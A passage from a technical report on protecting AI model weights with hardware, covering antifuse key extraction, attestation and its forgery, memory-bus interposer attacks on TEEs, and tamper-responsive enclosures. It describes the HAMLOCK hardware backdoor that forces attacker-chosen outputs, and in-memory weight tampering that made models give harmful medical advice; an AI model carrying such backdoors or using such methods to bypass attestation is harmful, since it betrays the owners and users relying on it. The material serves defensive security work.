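Zonenberg and colleagues removed the layers above the antifuses and scanned what remained with a focused ion beam, under which bits set to 1 look brighter. Such an instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory may rent one out for around $200 an hour, or two to three times that with an operator. The researchers estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to develop the method on spare chips and then one to two days per target. At those rates, even two eight-hour days on the machine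 with an operator would cost less than $10,000, RAND's budget for a lone professional. The technique is an established way to analyse faulty chips, and the researchers expect it to work on other antifuse memories, though they had not tried any at the time of the contest. The attack destroys the chip, so the owner will find it missing or ruined, but by then the attacker has the key.

The published method cannot always read individual bits, because antifuses in this memory come in pairs that share a contact, and the image shows only whether at least one of the pair is a 1. If a key is stored next to blank memory, every neighbouring bit is 0, so the image reveals the key. Raspberry Pi therefore recommends storing the opposite of each bit beside it, so that every pair contains exactly one 1 and all the pairs look the same. An attacker might still tell the two bits in a pair apart by cutting individual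 connections with the ion beam, which Raspberry Pi treats as a possible future attack.

Raspberry Pi also recommends a different key for every device. This protects many consumer products well but does much less for model weights, because an attacker needs only one server's key and the matching disks.

How an antifuse stores a bit also affects whether a device can destroy its own key. Zonenberg and colleagues' analysis shows a hole through the oxide, although Raspberry Pi's guide describes antifuses as storing charge, like flash memory. A device could drain a charge, but it cannot repair a hole, so to destroy an antifuse key under attack it would have to burn the remaining 0s into 1s. That takes power and a working high-voltage circuit. Memory that loses its contents without power is easier to erase.

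Raspberry Pi has since opened a second contest, for recovering a key by measuring the chip's power use while it decrypts firmware. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), nobody had won after almost six months, so the company switched off some of the defences and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of a winner is weak evidence of security, because nobody won the first contest in its original month either, but four entries had succeeded by the end of that year.

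### Replacing the board, and attestation

Fixed firmware protects only the board that contains it. An attacker could swap the server's whole board for one with their own ROM, fuses and signing key, and the replacement would pass all its start-up checks. The owner therefore needs a way to identify the board remotely before sending it a secret.

Attestation provides one. As the server starts, each stage hashes the next stage before running it and adds the result to a running record. If R is the current record, m is the new hash and H is the hash function, the record becomes H(R, m). Software can extend the record but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program cannot remove the trace of its own loading. The exchange with the owner then has four steps:

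1. The owner's computer sends the server a new random number.
2. The server's security chip signs that number together with the record, using a private key that stays inside the chip.
3. The owner's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip and compares the record with the expected value.
4. If both are right, it sends the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only that chip can open it.

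The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. A false board could still pass the owner's questions to a genuine server elsewhere and relay the replies, but if the weights' key is encrypted to the genuine server's chip, the false board cannot decrypt it.

Attestation works only while the chip's private key stays secret and the first code it runs is secure. An attacker with the private key can sign any statement, and researchers have forged attestations from some confidential-computing systems. A flaw like the one behind checkm8 could let an attacker take over before the first measurement and record a false one.

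Attestation also describes software, so it can miss a change to the circuits. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) covers HAMLOCK, an attack that researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida built for image-recognition models on custom chips. They altered the weights of at most three neurons (the units that make up a neural network) so that a chosen pattern in an image produced unusually large values. A small added circuit detects those values, and another forces the model to give the attacker's answer. In its simplest form, the attack succeeded on every image with the pattern. Without the malicious chip, the model misclassified less than 1% of the same images, and two tools for detecting tampered models found no tampering.

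HAMLOCK needs an attacker in the supply chain who can influence both the chip and the model, and the researchers demonstrated it on image classifiers, which are much simpler than a large language model. Still, a chip with such circuits could have genuine firmware and sign an accurate attestation. To detect the attack, someone would have to examine the silicon or test the model on the actual chip, and testing would work only if the testers happened to use the trigger pattern.

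### Data memory and neighbouring controllers

Start-up checks examine code before it runs. They do not detect later changes to data, and on an AI server the weights are data. The server may check the weight file against its fingerprint when loading it, but the weights then stay in ordinary memory for weeks while the model answers questions.

Small changes to the weights in memory can ruin a model. Rowhammer is an attack that reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in nearby rows flip. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes an experiment on Nvidia's A6000 graphics processor in which flipping well-chosen bits in the weights cut a model's accuracy from 80% to below 1%. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that in 2026 two teams used flipped bits in the memory of two Nvidia cards to take full control of the host machine. The attack required the IOMMU, hardware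 that restricts which parts of memory a device can reach, to be off, which is the default in the start-up settings.

The main processor also shares the server with other computers that have their own firmware. A baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely, even when it is switched off. A data processing unit (DPU) handles networking, encryption and other work for the main processor. Either may have access to the main processor's memory or settings. A team at NVIDIA found that one server's BMC could write directly to the flash chip holding the main processor's start-up settings, and used this access to turn off the main processor's signature checks.

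In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a 2026 conference talk, Lyakhov and Michael of the security firm Eclypsium bypassed secure start-up on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, installed malicious start-up code there, and used the DPU to attack the host server's memory. Eclypsium researchers then used this kind of access to change a model's weights in memory, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News in October 2026. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and another produced advice that a user with chest pain should stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack takes less than a minute, and the user sees no sign of it.

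For the attack to work, the attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches a DPU or BMC, and certain security settings must be off. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry did not already know, and that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that the effectiveness of such protections depends on how operators configure and use them, and said it was working with Nvidia to make them effective. CNN consulted two outside specialists, who found the work credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, called it fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access, the feature that lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor.

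Nvidia and Eclypsium can both be right. The technique is old and a known setting may stop it, but an owner still has to make sure it is on for every server. The demonstration showed altered answers, but the DPU access that CNN describes also lets an attacker read the machine's memory. If the weights are in memory as plaintext, an attacker could steal them the same way.

Repeating the fingerprint check while the model runs would shorten how long altered weights could go unnoticed. The check would still not be conclusive, since an attacker who can write to memory may also be able to alter the checking program.

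### Keeping or removing the update route

Removing every way to update a device's firmware protects it from stolen signing keys and dishonest signers, because no signature can then change it. But the owner also cannot repair the firmware. Blocking Hextree's attack on the original RP2350 involves a smaller version of this trade-off. Customers can prevent the attack by permanently disabling start-up over USB, but they can then no longer update the firmware that way.

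Raspberry Pi advises its customers to keep a way to install updates, and notes that laws in many parts of the world are beginning to require one. Its own design is a compromise in which the ROM is permanent, but the program that decrypts the customer's firmware is stored outside the ROM and needs only a valid signature. The company can therefore improve that program's defences as new attacks appear.

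A data centre can use fixed firmware more easily than a phone maker can. Apple had no practical way to replace the chips in millions of phones after the checkm8 exploit. The owner of a few thousand servers can withdraw their keys, take them out of service and fit new boards. However, a flaw in fixed code affects every identical board. New chips can take months to arrive, and until then the owner would have to shut down the whole fleet or keep running machines with a known weakness. If the firmware could be changed, a signed update might reach every server in a day.

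For model weights, a leak is worse than lost service. This favours a very small permanent ROM, which leaves less room for mistakes, and signed updates for all the firmware that runs after it. The owner can treat each update like a repair, withdrawing the key to the weights until the server has been checked. The signing key is then among the owner's most valuable assets, and no employee should be able to use it alone.

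### Weights built permanently into silicon

A designer could go further and put the weights themselves in mask ROM, next to the circuits that multiply by them. Then neither a DPU with full access to ordinary memory, nor Rowhammer, nor an update signed with a stolen key could change the weights. To alter them permanently, an attacker would have to replace the chip or interfere with its design or manufacture.

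The model's behaviour would be less secure than its weights. Rewritable memory would still hold users' questions, intermediate results and answers, along with any small set of adjustable weights added later to correct the model. An attacker could also inject faults to disturb the arithmetic, or add circuits like HAMLOCK's, which change the answer after the weights have been applied.

Fixing the weights does not make them secret. Before Zonenberg and colleagues' result, the usual argument for antifuses was that they were harder to read than mask ROM, whose contents are part of the chip's visible structure. An antifuse array that could hold the weights would also be impractically large. The RP2350's array holds 98,304 bits in about 0.078 square millimetres, so a terabyte at that density would cover more than six square metres of silicon. Newer manufacturing processes are denser, but antifuses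 still suit keys better than models.

The more data the chips hold, the longer a thief with a microscope would need to read it. Suppose an automated instrument could read 100,000 bits of mask ROM per second, including the time to prepare the chips. It would take about two and a half years to read a terabyte. Ten instruments working on different parts would take three months, well within the year that RAND allows for a standard state operation. One instrument could read a small model of 8 billion weights at 4 bits each in less than four days. The thief could also read the weights less accurately than a key, since a model would probably tolerate some wrong bits. And because every set of chips holds the same weights, the thief could use discarded or faulty ones without touching a running server.

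The weights could also be stolen during manufacturing. The masks contain the weights, so the companies that prepare the masks and make the chips would receive them in a form they could copy. An owner who instead loads the weights into a finished server can keep them from those companies.

A stolen chip is also a working copy of the weights. When weights are in ordinary memory, cutting the power removes the plaintext, and erasing the key makes the encrypted file useless. Mask ROM keeps its contents without power, so a tamper response would have to physically destroy the chip. The designer could instead encrypt the weights in ROM and keep the key in erasable memory, which would also prevent the factory from reading the weights. But the chip would then have to decrypt the weights each time it used them, losing some of the speed and simplicity gained by placing them beside the arithmetic. The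 security of the weights would also depend on protecting a short key again.

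## Reading secrets from chips and memory buses

Wherever the weights are stored, their secrecy usually depends on a short key, and an attacker may try to read that key directly from the hardware. Anderson and Kuhn warned in 1996 against trusting tamper resistance to prevent this. Attackers were routinely breaking smartcards, and the two researchers found vulnerabilities even in a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available.

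Tamper resistance does raise the price of reading a secret, in money, time, skill and access. If an attack costs D to develop and c to carry out on each device, the total for n devices is

cost = D + n × c.

A criminal who extracts keys from bank cards pays c for every card, so even a modest c can make the scheme unprofitable. Someone stealing model weights needs to succeed only once, so cost alone deters them only if D + c is more than the weights are worth to them. D, the cost of developing the attack, falls steeply once somebody publishes the method.

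### Non-invasive, semi-invasive and invasive attacks

Engineers classify physical attacks by what the attacker does to the chip. In a non-invasive attack, the attacker leaves the chip's package closed and either measures signals from outside, such as power use, or disturbs the chip, as Muench did when he briefly lowered the RP2350's supply voltage.

In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker opens the package to expose the silicon but does not cut the circuits or make electrical contact with them. Courdesses's laser attack on the RP2350 was semi-invasive. In an invasive attack, the attacker touches internal wires with fine needles or removes material from the chip, as Zonenberg and colleagues did to read the RP2350's antifuses.

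The ranges below are rough and apply to someone repeating a known method on a chip without special defences. Developing a new method can take months.

| | Non-invasive | Semi-invasive | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The circuit board, usually while it is running | The bare surface of the chip | The circuits inside the chip |
| Equipment | Probes and signal recorders, from under $100 to several thousand dollars | Tools for opening packages, a microscope and a laser, often tens of thousands of dollars | A probing station or ion beam, up to several hundred thousand dollars, or rented by the hour |
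| Time per device | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Days to weeks |
| Skill | Practical electronics | Electronics, optics and sample preparation | Experience in a chip-analysis laboratory |
| Visible trace on the chip | Usually none | An opened package | Permanent damage, often a dead chip |

The last row covers only the chip. Even a non-invasive attacker may have to break a seal on a server's lid to reach the circuit board.

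Materials around a chip can make an attack harder, though sometimes by less than their designers expect. *Tamper Resistance* describes security modules whose makers set the core in hard epoxy, expecting that scraping it away would damage the components. But a patient attacker could expose a chip with a knife and place a probe on it. For the widely used ciphers RSA, DES and AES, an attacker who can follow a single bit position throughout the computation can recover the key.

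### How confidential computing protects memory

A server's main processor exchanges data with its memory modules over a bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. If the data is unencrypted, anyone who taps the wires can read it. Removing the modules can also work, because memory chips keep their contents for several seconds after losing power, and for longer when cold. In 2008 Halderman and colleagues used this effect to recover encryption keys from PCs, using freezing spray to cool the chips, in what became known as the cold boot attack.

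Confidential computing counters both methods by keeping the memory's encryption engine and its key inside the processor. The processor also stops other software, including the operating system, from reading the protected region, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX creates a TEE for part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a server with others.

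Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's system encrypts the connection between the main processor and the GPU, and the links between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for these connections only after the attestation checks succeed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that this protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion by close to zero.

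A developer could therefore rent servers without giving the cloud provider the model's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for this in which the attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system and its administrators.

The processor makers assume much less about an attacker who can touch the wires. Their memory encryption is deterministic. If K is the key, A the memory address and P the plaintext, the ciphertext is

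C = E(K, A, P).

Writing the same data to the same address therefore produces the same ciphertext as long as K stays the same. Someone recording the bus cannot decrypt C, but they can see when a value recurs.

Intel's original SGX, for PCs, avoided this by mixing in a value that changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The new design also dropped the checks that would detect altered data or the replacement of newer ciphertext with an older version. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the same industry-wide trend towards TEEs with very low overhead and less resistance to physical attack.

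Intel disclosed these limits in 2021, but not everyone who recommends the technology takes them into account. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a guide for AI developers, repeats the company Vaultody's claim that such enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

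| Attack | Hardware tested | Stated cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, including reading and writing on SGX |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The machine's SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel key that can vouch for false attestations, and signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD |

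Battering RAM, an active attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. An attacker can then reach protected data through an address the processor does not guard. Intel and AMD added start-up checks against this trick after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the interposer behaves normally during those checks and redirects addresses only after the attacker flips a switch.

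The WireTap attack, developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only records traffic on the memory bus. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes an interposer made from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team extracted the key within 45 minutes.

The method exploits the repeated ciphertexts. Signing software often processes its secret number a few bits at a time, fetching one of a small set of precomputed values from memory for each group. A four-bit group selects one of 16 values. An observer who has learned what each of the 16 looks like when encrypted can recognise every fetch, so 64 fetches reveal a 256-bit key without any decryption.

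TEE.fail, by members of the same group, extended the attack to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated signal recorders. They also needed control of the server's operating system, partly because their equipment could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels.

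Researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestations, from an Intel machine with every security update installed. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from other software on the host but not from someone reading the memory bus, and the researchers recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

Reports differ on how long TEE.fail takes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes. A press report that Schneier quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* calls it a three-minute attack. The shorter figure may exclude some of the preparation.

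### The vendors' replies

In response to the two DDR4 attacks, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with an interposer. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, but pointed to an integrity mode on its newer server processors that adds protection against attacks that manipulate memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigations.

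The companies had published these limits before the attacks. But customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the machine's operator, who has the easiest access to its memory slots. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain networks that relied on TEEs in this way, admitting computers from unknown owners as long as the attestation was valid.

Owners of current machines cannot expect a fix. Intel told the researchers that an update cannot change how the encryption engine works. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, and notes that Intel discontinued the PC version of SGX partly because of its performance.

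### Sending weights to a false machine

Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than reading one server's memory. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the developer keeps the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, and a key management service releases the decryption key only to a server with a valid attestation. The service encrypts the decryption key under a new public key included in the attestation.

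A thief could buy a server of a type that the service accepts and extract its attestation key at home. With that key, they could sign a statement that the approved software is running inside a TEE, and include their own public key. The signature leads back to Intel's certificate, so the service would send the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a network connection to the service, which a careful developer would restrict. But they would never have to touch the developer's servers, so guards and seals around those servers would not stop them.

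Pattern Labs and Anthropic recognise this dependence, and their design requires the cloud provider to guarantee that nobody has obtained the private attestation key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key management service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, and logging every use. A forged request could then succeed only if it arrived while the service was online, and the log might later reveal it.

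According to the Ritual engineer's essay, the WireTap team joined a test version of the Secret blockchain network with a forged attestation and received its master key. Every validating computer in that network holds the same master key, much as every server running a given model needs the same weights. The TEE.fail team instead obtained the master key by reading a node's private key from its protected memory. Guarding only the attestation keys would therefore not have protected the master key.

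### Consequences for GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues extended the forgery to Nvidia's confidential computing. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and passed the checks while running a chatbot interface and a notebook program without any TEE protection.

The published attack did not extract a key from the GPU or read the GPU's memory. The largest data-centre GPUs have their memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. An attacker with a forged attestation doesn't need to read GPU memory, because the weights arrive on a machine the attacker already controls and can copy them from.

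In their draft standard for the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment in the main processor for memory isolation and code verification, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They want accelerators that can deny the host access on their own, with tamper protection for the parts where data is in plaintext.

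RAND's two highest levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, require a TEE with protection against physical attack. The processors in the 2025 studies do not meet this requirement, and newer research designs often do not either. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes attestations about the properties of large models, puts memory-bus interposers and swapped GPUs out of scope.

### Attacks in 2026 that need no interposer

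Some recent attacks get similar results through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited weak access control in its fuse controller.

Memory aliasing, the technique behind Battering RAM, can now also be carried out in software. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* describes an attack in which a script changes the size that some consumer memory modules report. The computer then uses addresses that have no memory of their own, and some of them lead to data that Windows should protect. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) used aliasing against Arm processors from an ordinary program without kernel access.

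These results weaken the usual assumption that an attack first shown with hardware will always need someone at the machine. They do not show that TEE.fail can be carried out remotely. Milan is an older AMD generation, and the Windows attack depends on unprotected consumer modules.

### Checking which machine sent the attestation

Several responses to the 2025 attacks do not change the memory encryption but instead check who manages the machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest an approved list of individual processors known to be in secure places. A developer that owns its servers could compile this list as it installs them.

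Sakurai's TEE Anchor does this with certificates. Each processor has a unique identifier, which its maker has already tied to its attestation key. The scheme then adds two steps:

1. When an organisation installs a machine, it signs a certificate containing the processor's identifier.
2. When the machine later sends an attestation, the recipient checks that the identifier matches one in the organisation's certificates.

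A thief who extracts the key from a server bought elsewhere can still forge an attestation, but it will carry the wrong machine's identifier. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems. The version for Arm servers ran only in an emulator because the hardware was not yet available.

Intel and AMD have comparable schemes. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its own machines, and AMD can issue attestation keys tied to a particular cloud provider. The Ritual engineer wrote earlier in 2026 that the tools for Intel's scheme had not yet shipped, but Sakurai reported in September that Intel includes the scheme in its attestation software.

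Support still varied between clouds when the essay appeared. Microsoft's attestations showed that a machine was running in Azure. Google's standard attestations for Intel and AMD virtual machines carried no Google signature showing that the hardware was in a Google data centre. The engineer could therefore run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same as one from Google. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

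All these schemes assume that attackers have no physical access to the approved machines. Sakurai excludes poor physical security and tampering in the supply chain. If a technician extracts the key from a server on the list, any attestation forged with it will carry an approved identifier. The same can happen after a server is sold if the organisation forgets to revoke its certificate.

### What memory encryption still stops

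Memory encryption still stops many easier attacks. A thief who removes the memory modules, chilled or not, gets only ciphertext. Another customer on the same machine cannot read the protected region, and neither can an administrator who controls only the software. A TEE would also normally stop a compromised device, such as the DPU in Eclypsium's attack, from reading weights that the main processor keeps in protected memory.

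The attacks are also harder in a working data centre than in a laboratory, because an attacker has to get the equipment past the guards, open the right server and fit the interposer. For TEE.fail they also need control of the operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls such an operation "loud" because it involves a chain of people who know what is happening. It also notes that the data centre's physical security is then the only obstacle to a cheap attack.

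Fitting an interposer normally requires shutting the server down, which gives the owner a warning. The shutdown clears the plaintext weights from memory, and the server must send a new attestation before it can receive the key again. The owner can keep the weights off a server that still contains an interposer by withholding the key after any unexplained outage until someone has checked the memory slots.

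The check may come too late to protect the attestation key, because an attacker can extract it even when the machine holds no weights. They could then remove the interposer and leave the server as they found it. KU Leuven warns that someone with access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, can carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. The owner should therefore also renew the machine's identity after an unexplained outage. According to the essay, a factory reset gives an Intel platform a new identifier, so forgeries made under the old identifier fail if the recipient accepts only current endorsements.

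### Delay, cost and rare skills

The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000, the budget RAND assigns to an amateur attacker. RAND's amateur also has limited expertise and no prior access to the target, and those limits now protect a server more than the price of the tools does. An attacker who can practise on their own machine needs to work quickly only during the final visit to the target.

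Tamper resistance can make that visit longer. In the earlier example, guards needed fifteen minutes to reach the server, about as long as the essay allows for TEE.fail, so an alarm at the start would leave them no margin. If the owner covers the memory slots and the surrounding board with a hard enclosure that takes an hour to open without wrecking the machine, the same alarm gives the guards about an hour and a quarter.

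When an attack requires rare skills, fewer people can carry it out and the list of suspects is shorter. A criminal group may also have to recruit a specialist who could later inform on it. These advantages shrink as researchers publish their methods and old laboratory equipment becomes available second-hand. Chuang and colleagues consider their attack within reach of computer hobbyists, but reading antifuses still requires an ion beam and someone who can operate it.

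## Enclosures that sense intrusion and erase the secret

A hard enclosure over the memory slots gives guards more time to reach the sealed server, but it still depends on them arriving. Tamper response avoids that wait by connecting sensors directly to a circuit that erases the keys. In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2022) cite a 1973 lecture by David Boak of the US National Security Agency, who said that without self-destruction even the best safes would keep out an expert for only several minutes. They note that electronics have improved since then, but steel has not become correspondingly harder.

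### From lid switches to sensing meshes

The first hardware security modules for banks kept their keys in static RAM, which needs constant power to hold data. According to *Tamper Resistance*, makers ran the memory's power supply through switches in the lid, so opening the case erased the keys. This also protected the keys from maintenance engineers, who erased them by lifting the lid to change the batteries. The bank's own staff then reloaded the keys. But an attacker could avoid triggering the switches by cutting through the casing.

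Makers then put a sensor around the whole device. In the mid-1980s, IBM's µABYSS design wound loops of thin wire around the circuits and set them in epoxy, so that cutting or drilling would break a wire and erase the keys. An attacker could still expose the wires intact by slow sandblasting and then bypass them. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270 security token while it was still powered, showing that good laboratory technique could defeat wires in epoxy.

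The IBM 4758, the leading commercial security module of the early 2000s, replaced the loose wire with a printed mesh. An attacker working inwards would meet four layers:

1. A block of potting, a plastic that fills the space around the mesh. It is chemically similar to the mesh, so someone cutting into it has difficulty even finding the conducting tracks.
2. A flexible urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conducting patterns. A circuit inside the module watches them for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity.
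3. Solid aluminium shielding, which blocks radio signals that could reveal the keys. It lies inside the mesh so that nobody can cut a slot in it to act as an antenna.
4. The circuit board, with the processor, the key memory, and sensors for abnormal temperature and radiation.

A battery keeps the sensors and the key memory running when the module has no other power. The module has to erase only a key, because everything else can be kept encrypted in ordinary storage. Overwriting a 256-bit key takes microseconds, even if the key protects a terabyte of weights.

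A mesh can still miss a small breach. Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bypassing a 5-millimetre square in a mesh 100 millimetres on each side changes its resistance by only 0.25%. To detect this, the monitoring circuit must measure resistance to about one part in 500, and the mesh's resistance must be equally stable as the temperature changes.

Anderson and his students tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. But they extracted keys and PINs by sending a series of valid commands to the banking software that most customers ran on it. A mesh cannot detect such an attack, because nothing touches the module. The later 4765 kept much the same design, with some bugs corrected.

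### Erasing the key before the attacker can read it

Tamper response is the timely-detection condition applied inside the device. It succeeds only if

t(sense) + t(erase) < t(read),

where t(read) is the time from the first detectable sign of the intrusion until the attacker can read the secret.

Cutting the power to the key memory does not erase it immediately. This effect is called data remanence, and the cold boot attack exploits it. Traces of the data can also survive overwriting. Without power, static RAM can hold its contents for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker can therefore lengthen t(erase) by chilling the module before breaking in. To keep t(erase) short, a designer can use energy stored inside the enclosure to overwrite the key, and add an alarm that erases the key before the memory gets too cold.

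A module with a cold alarm may erase itself during normal shipping, because aircraft holds can fall to −40 °C. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived.

Remanence also varies between batches of the same static RAM chip, because manufacturers have no reason to control it. A design that passes a test may fail a year later with a newer batch. Flash memory is a poor place to store the key, since Skorobogatov recovered data from some flash microcontrollers after several erasures.

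A fixed key can leave an imprint in memory over the years. To avoid this, the device can store the key K as two random-looking parts, A and B, where K = A ⊕ B. (The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.) Every hour the device generates a new random string R and replaces the parts with A ⊕ R and B ⊕ R. The new parts still combine to give K, but no memory cell holds the same value for long. The processor must also delete the assembled key soon after each use.

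Very fast attacks are harder to stop because they can destroy the erasing circuit before it acts. Götte and Scheuermann consider an attacker who does this with a large hammer or a gun. A bullet at 400 metres per second crosses a 20-centimetre enclosure in half a millisecond. They suggest making the erasing circuit tough enough to finish erasing, or making the device so brittle that any such blow destroys the secret first. Some military equipment achieves the second result with thermite, a very hot-burning mixture, packed beside the memory chip in a steel can.

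### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic modules, came into force in September 2019 and takes its requirements from the international standard ISO 19790. It defines four levels, each of which adds requirements to the one below. The standard's term for erasing keys and other sensitive values is zeroization.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
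| 1 | Production-grade components with an ordinary protective coating, and no special tamper protection |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as a coating, seals or pick-resistant locks, and an opaque exterior |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, zeroization when someone opens a cover or door, and either protection against abnormal temperature and voltage or tests showing that they do not compromise the module |
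| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate zeroization, active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and protection against fault injection |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is large. IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the lowest three and the highest. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) compares two products certified under the previous version of the standard. Amazon's module for its key management service, at level 3, has a hard metal case and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767, at level 4, has a sensing mesh as well as voltage and temperature sensors. Anderson says that experts could often break level 3 devices easily, and that many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5".

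In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne were unsure how well they would resist an attack by a state.

Certification means that a licensed laboratory checked a module against a list of requirements. The certification level does not specify how much time or money an attack would take, so an owner cannot use it to calculate whether guards would arrive in time. Critics complained that earlier versions of the requirements missed software flaws, misuse of valid commands and some attacks that measure a device's emissions. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a Gemalto security module that let them install their own firmware and download all its secrets. A certificate also covers only the module inside its stated boundary,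 but the secret may pass through equipment outside it.

### Payment terminals with a gap between protected parts

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two certified and widely used payment terminals, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. These terminals read a customer's bank card and PIN. Both models contained tamper sensors, but the researchers tapped the connection between the card and the terminal on each.

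The University of Cambridge explains that the card sent its details to the terminal unencrypted, and the terminal sent the PIN to the card unencrypted for checking. Anyone listening on that connection received both without needing to break the terminal's keys or the chip on the card.

The researchers got into the Ingenico model through a compartment that users could open to change a SIM card. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes them as saying that an attack should have cost $25,000, but that they needed only "a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire and some creative thinking". With some practice, attaching the tap took minutes. In a later article, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009), they blamed both the terminals' design and their certification process.

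The sealed server could have the same fault. Its key chip might resist every known attack, and its accelerators might sit in a level 4 envelope, but if the key crosses the circuit board between them in plaintext, an attacker can tap the track that carries it. The memory-bus attacks of 2025 also worked outside the processor's package. A designer has to trace the whole route of the key and the weights, and enclose or encrypt each part of it.

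### Keys that come from the enclosure itself

An ordinary mesh gives no protection when its monitoring circuit has no power. Some smartcard chips check their shields only after power-up, so an attacker can cut through the shield with an ion beam while the chip is off. Larger modules avoid this weakness with a battery, but the battery limits the module's life.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is an object with tiny, random manufacturing differences that a circuit can measure and turn into a key. If the enclosure is the PUF, breaking it changes the measurements and destroys the key, even when the device has no power.

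*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studies one such design, B-TREPID, which was first published in 2018. B-TREPID is a flexible envelope, 18.5 by 9 centimetres, that wraps around a circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, which are 0.1 millimetres wide. A circuit measures 128 small differences in capacitance (the ability to store charge) where the layers cross. These differences contain at most an estimated 560 bits of randomness. A hole 0.3 millimetres across destroys at least two electrodes and removes about 80 of those bits.

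The measurements are never exactly the same twice, so the device has to recover a fixed key from varying data:

1. In the factory, the device chooses a random key and adds redundancy to it with an error-correcting code. Call the result C.
2. It measures the envelope, giving X, and stores W = C ⊕ X in ordinary memory.
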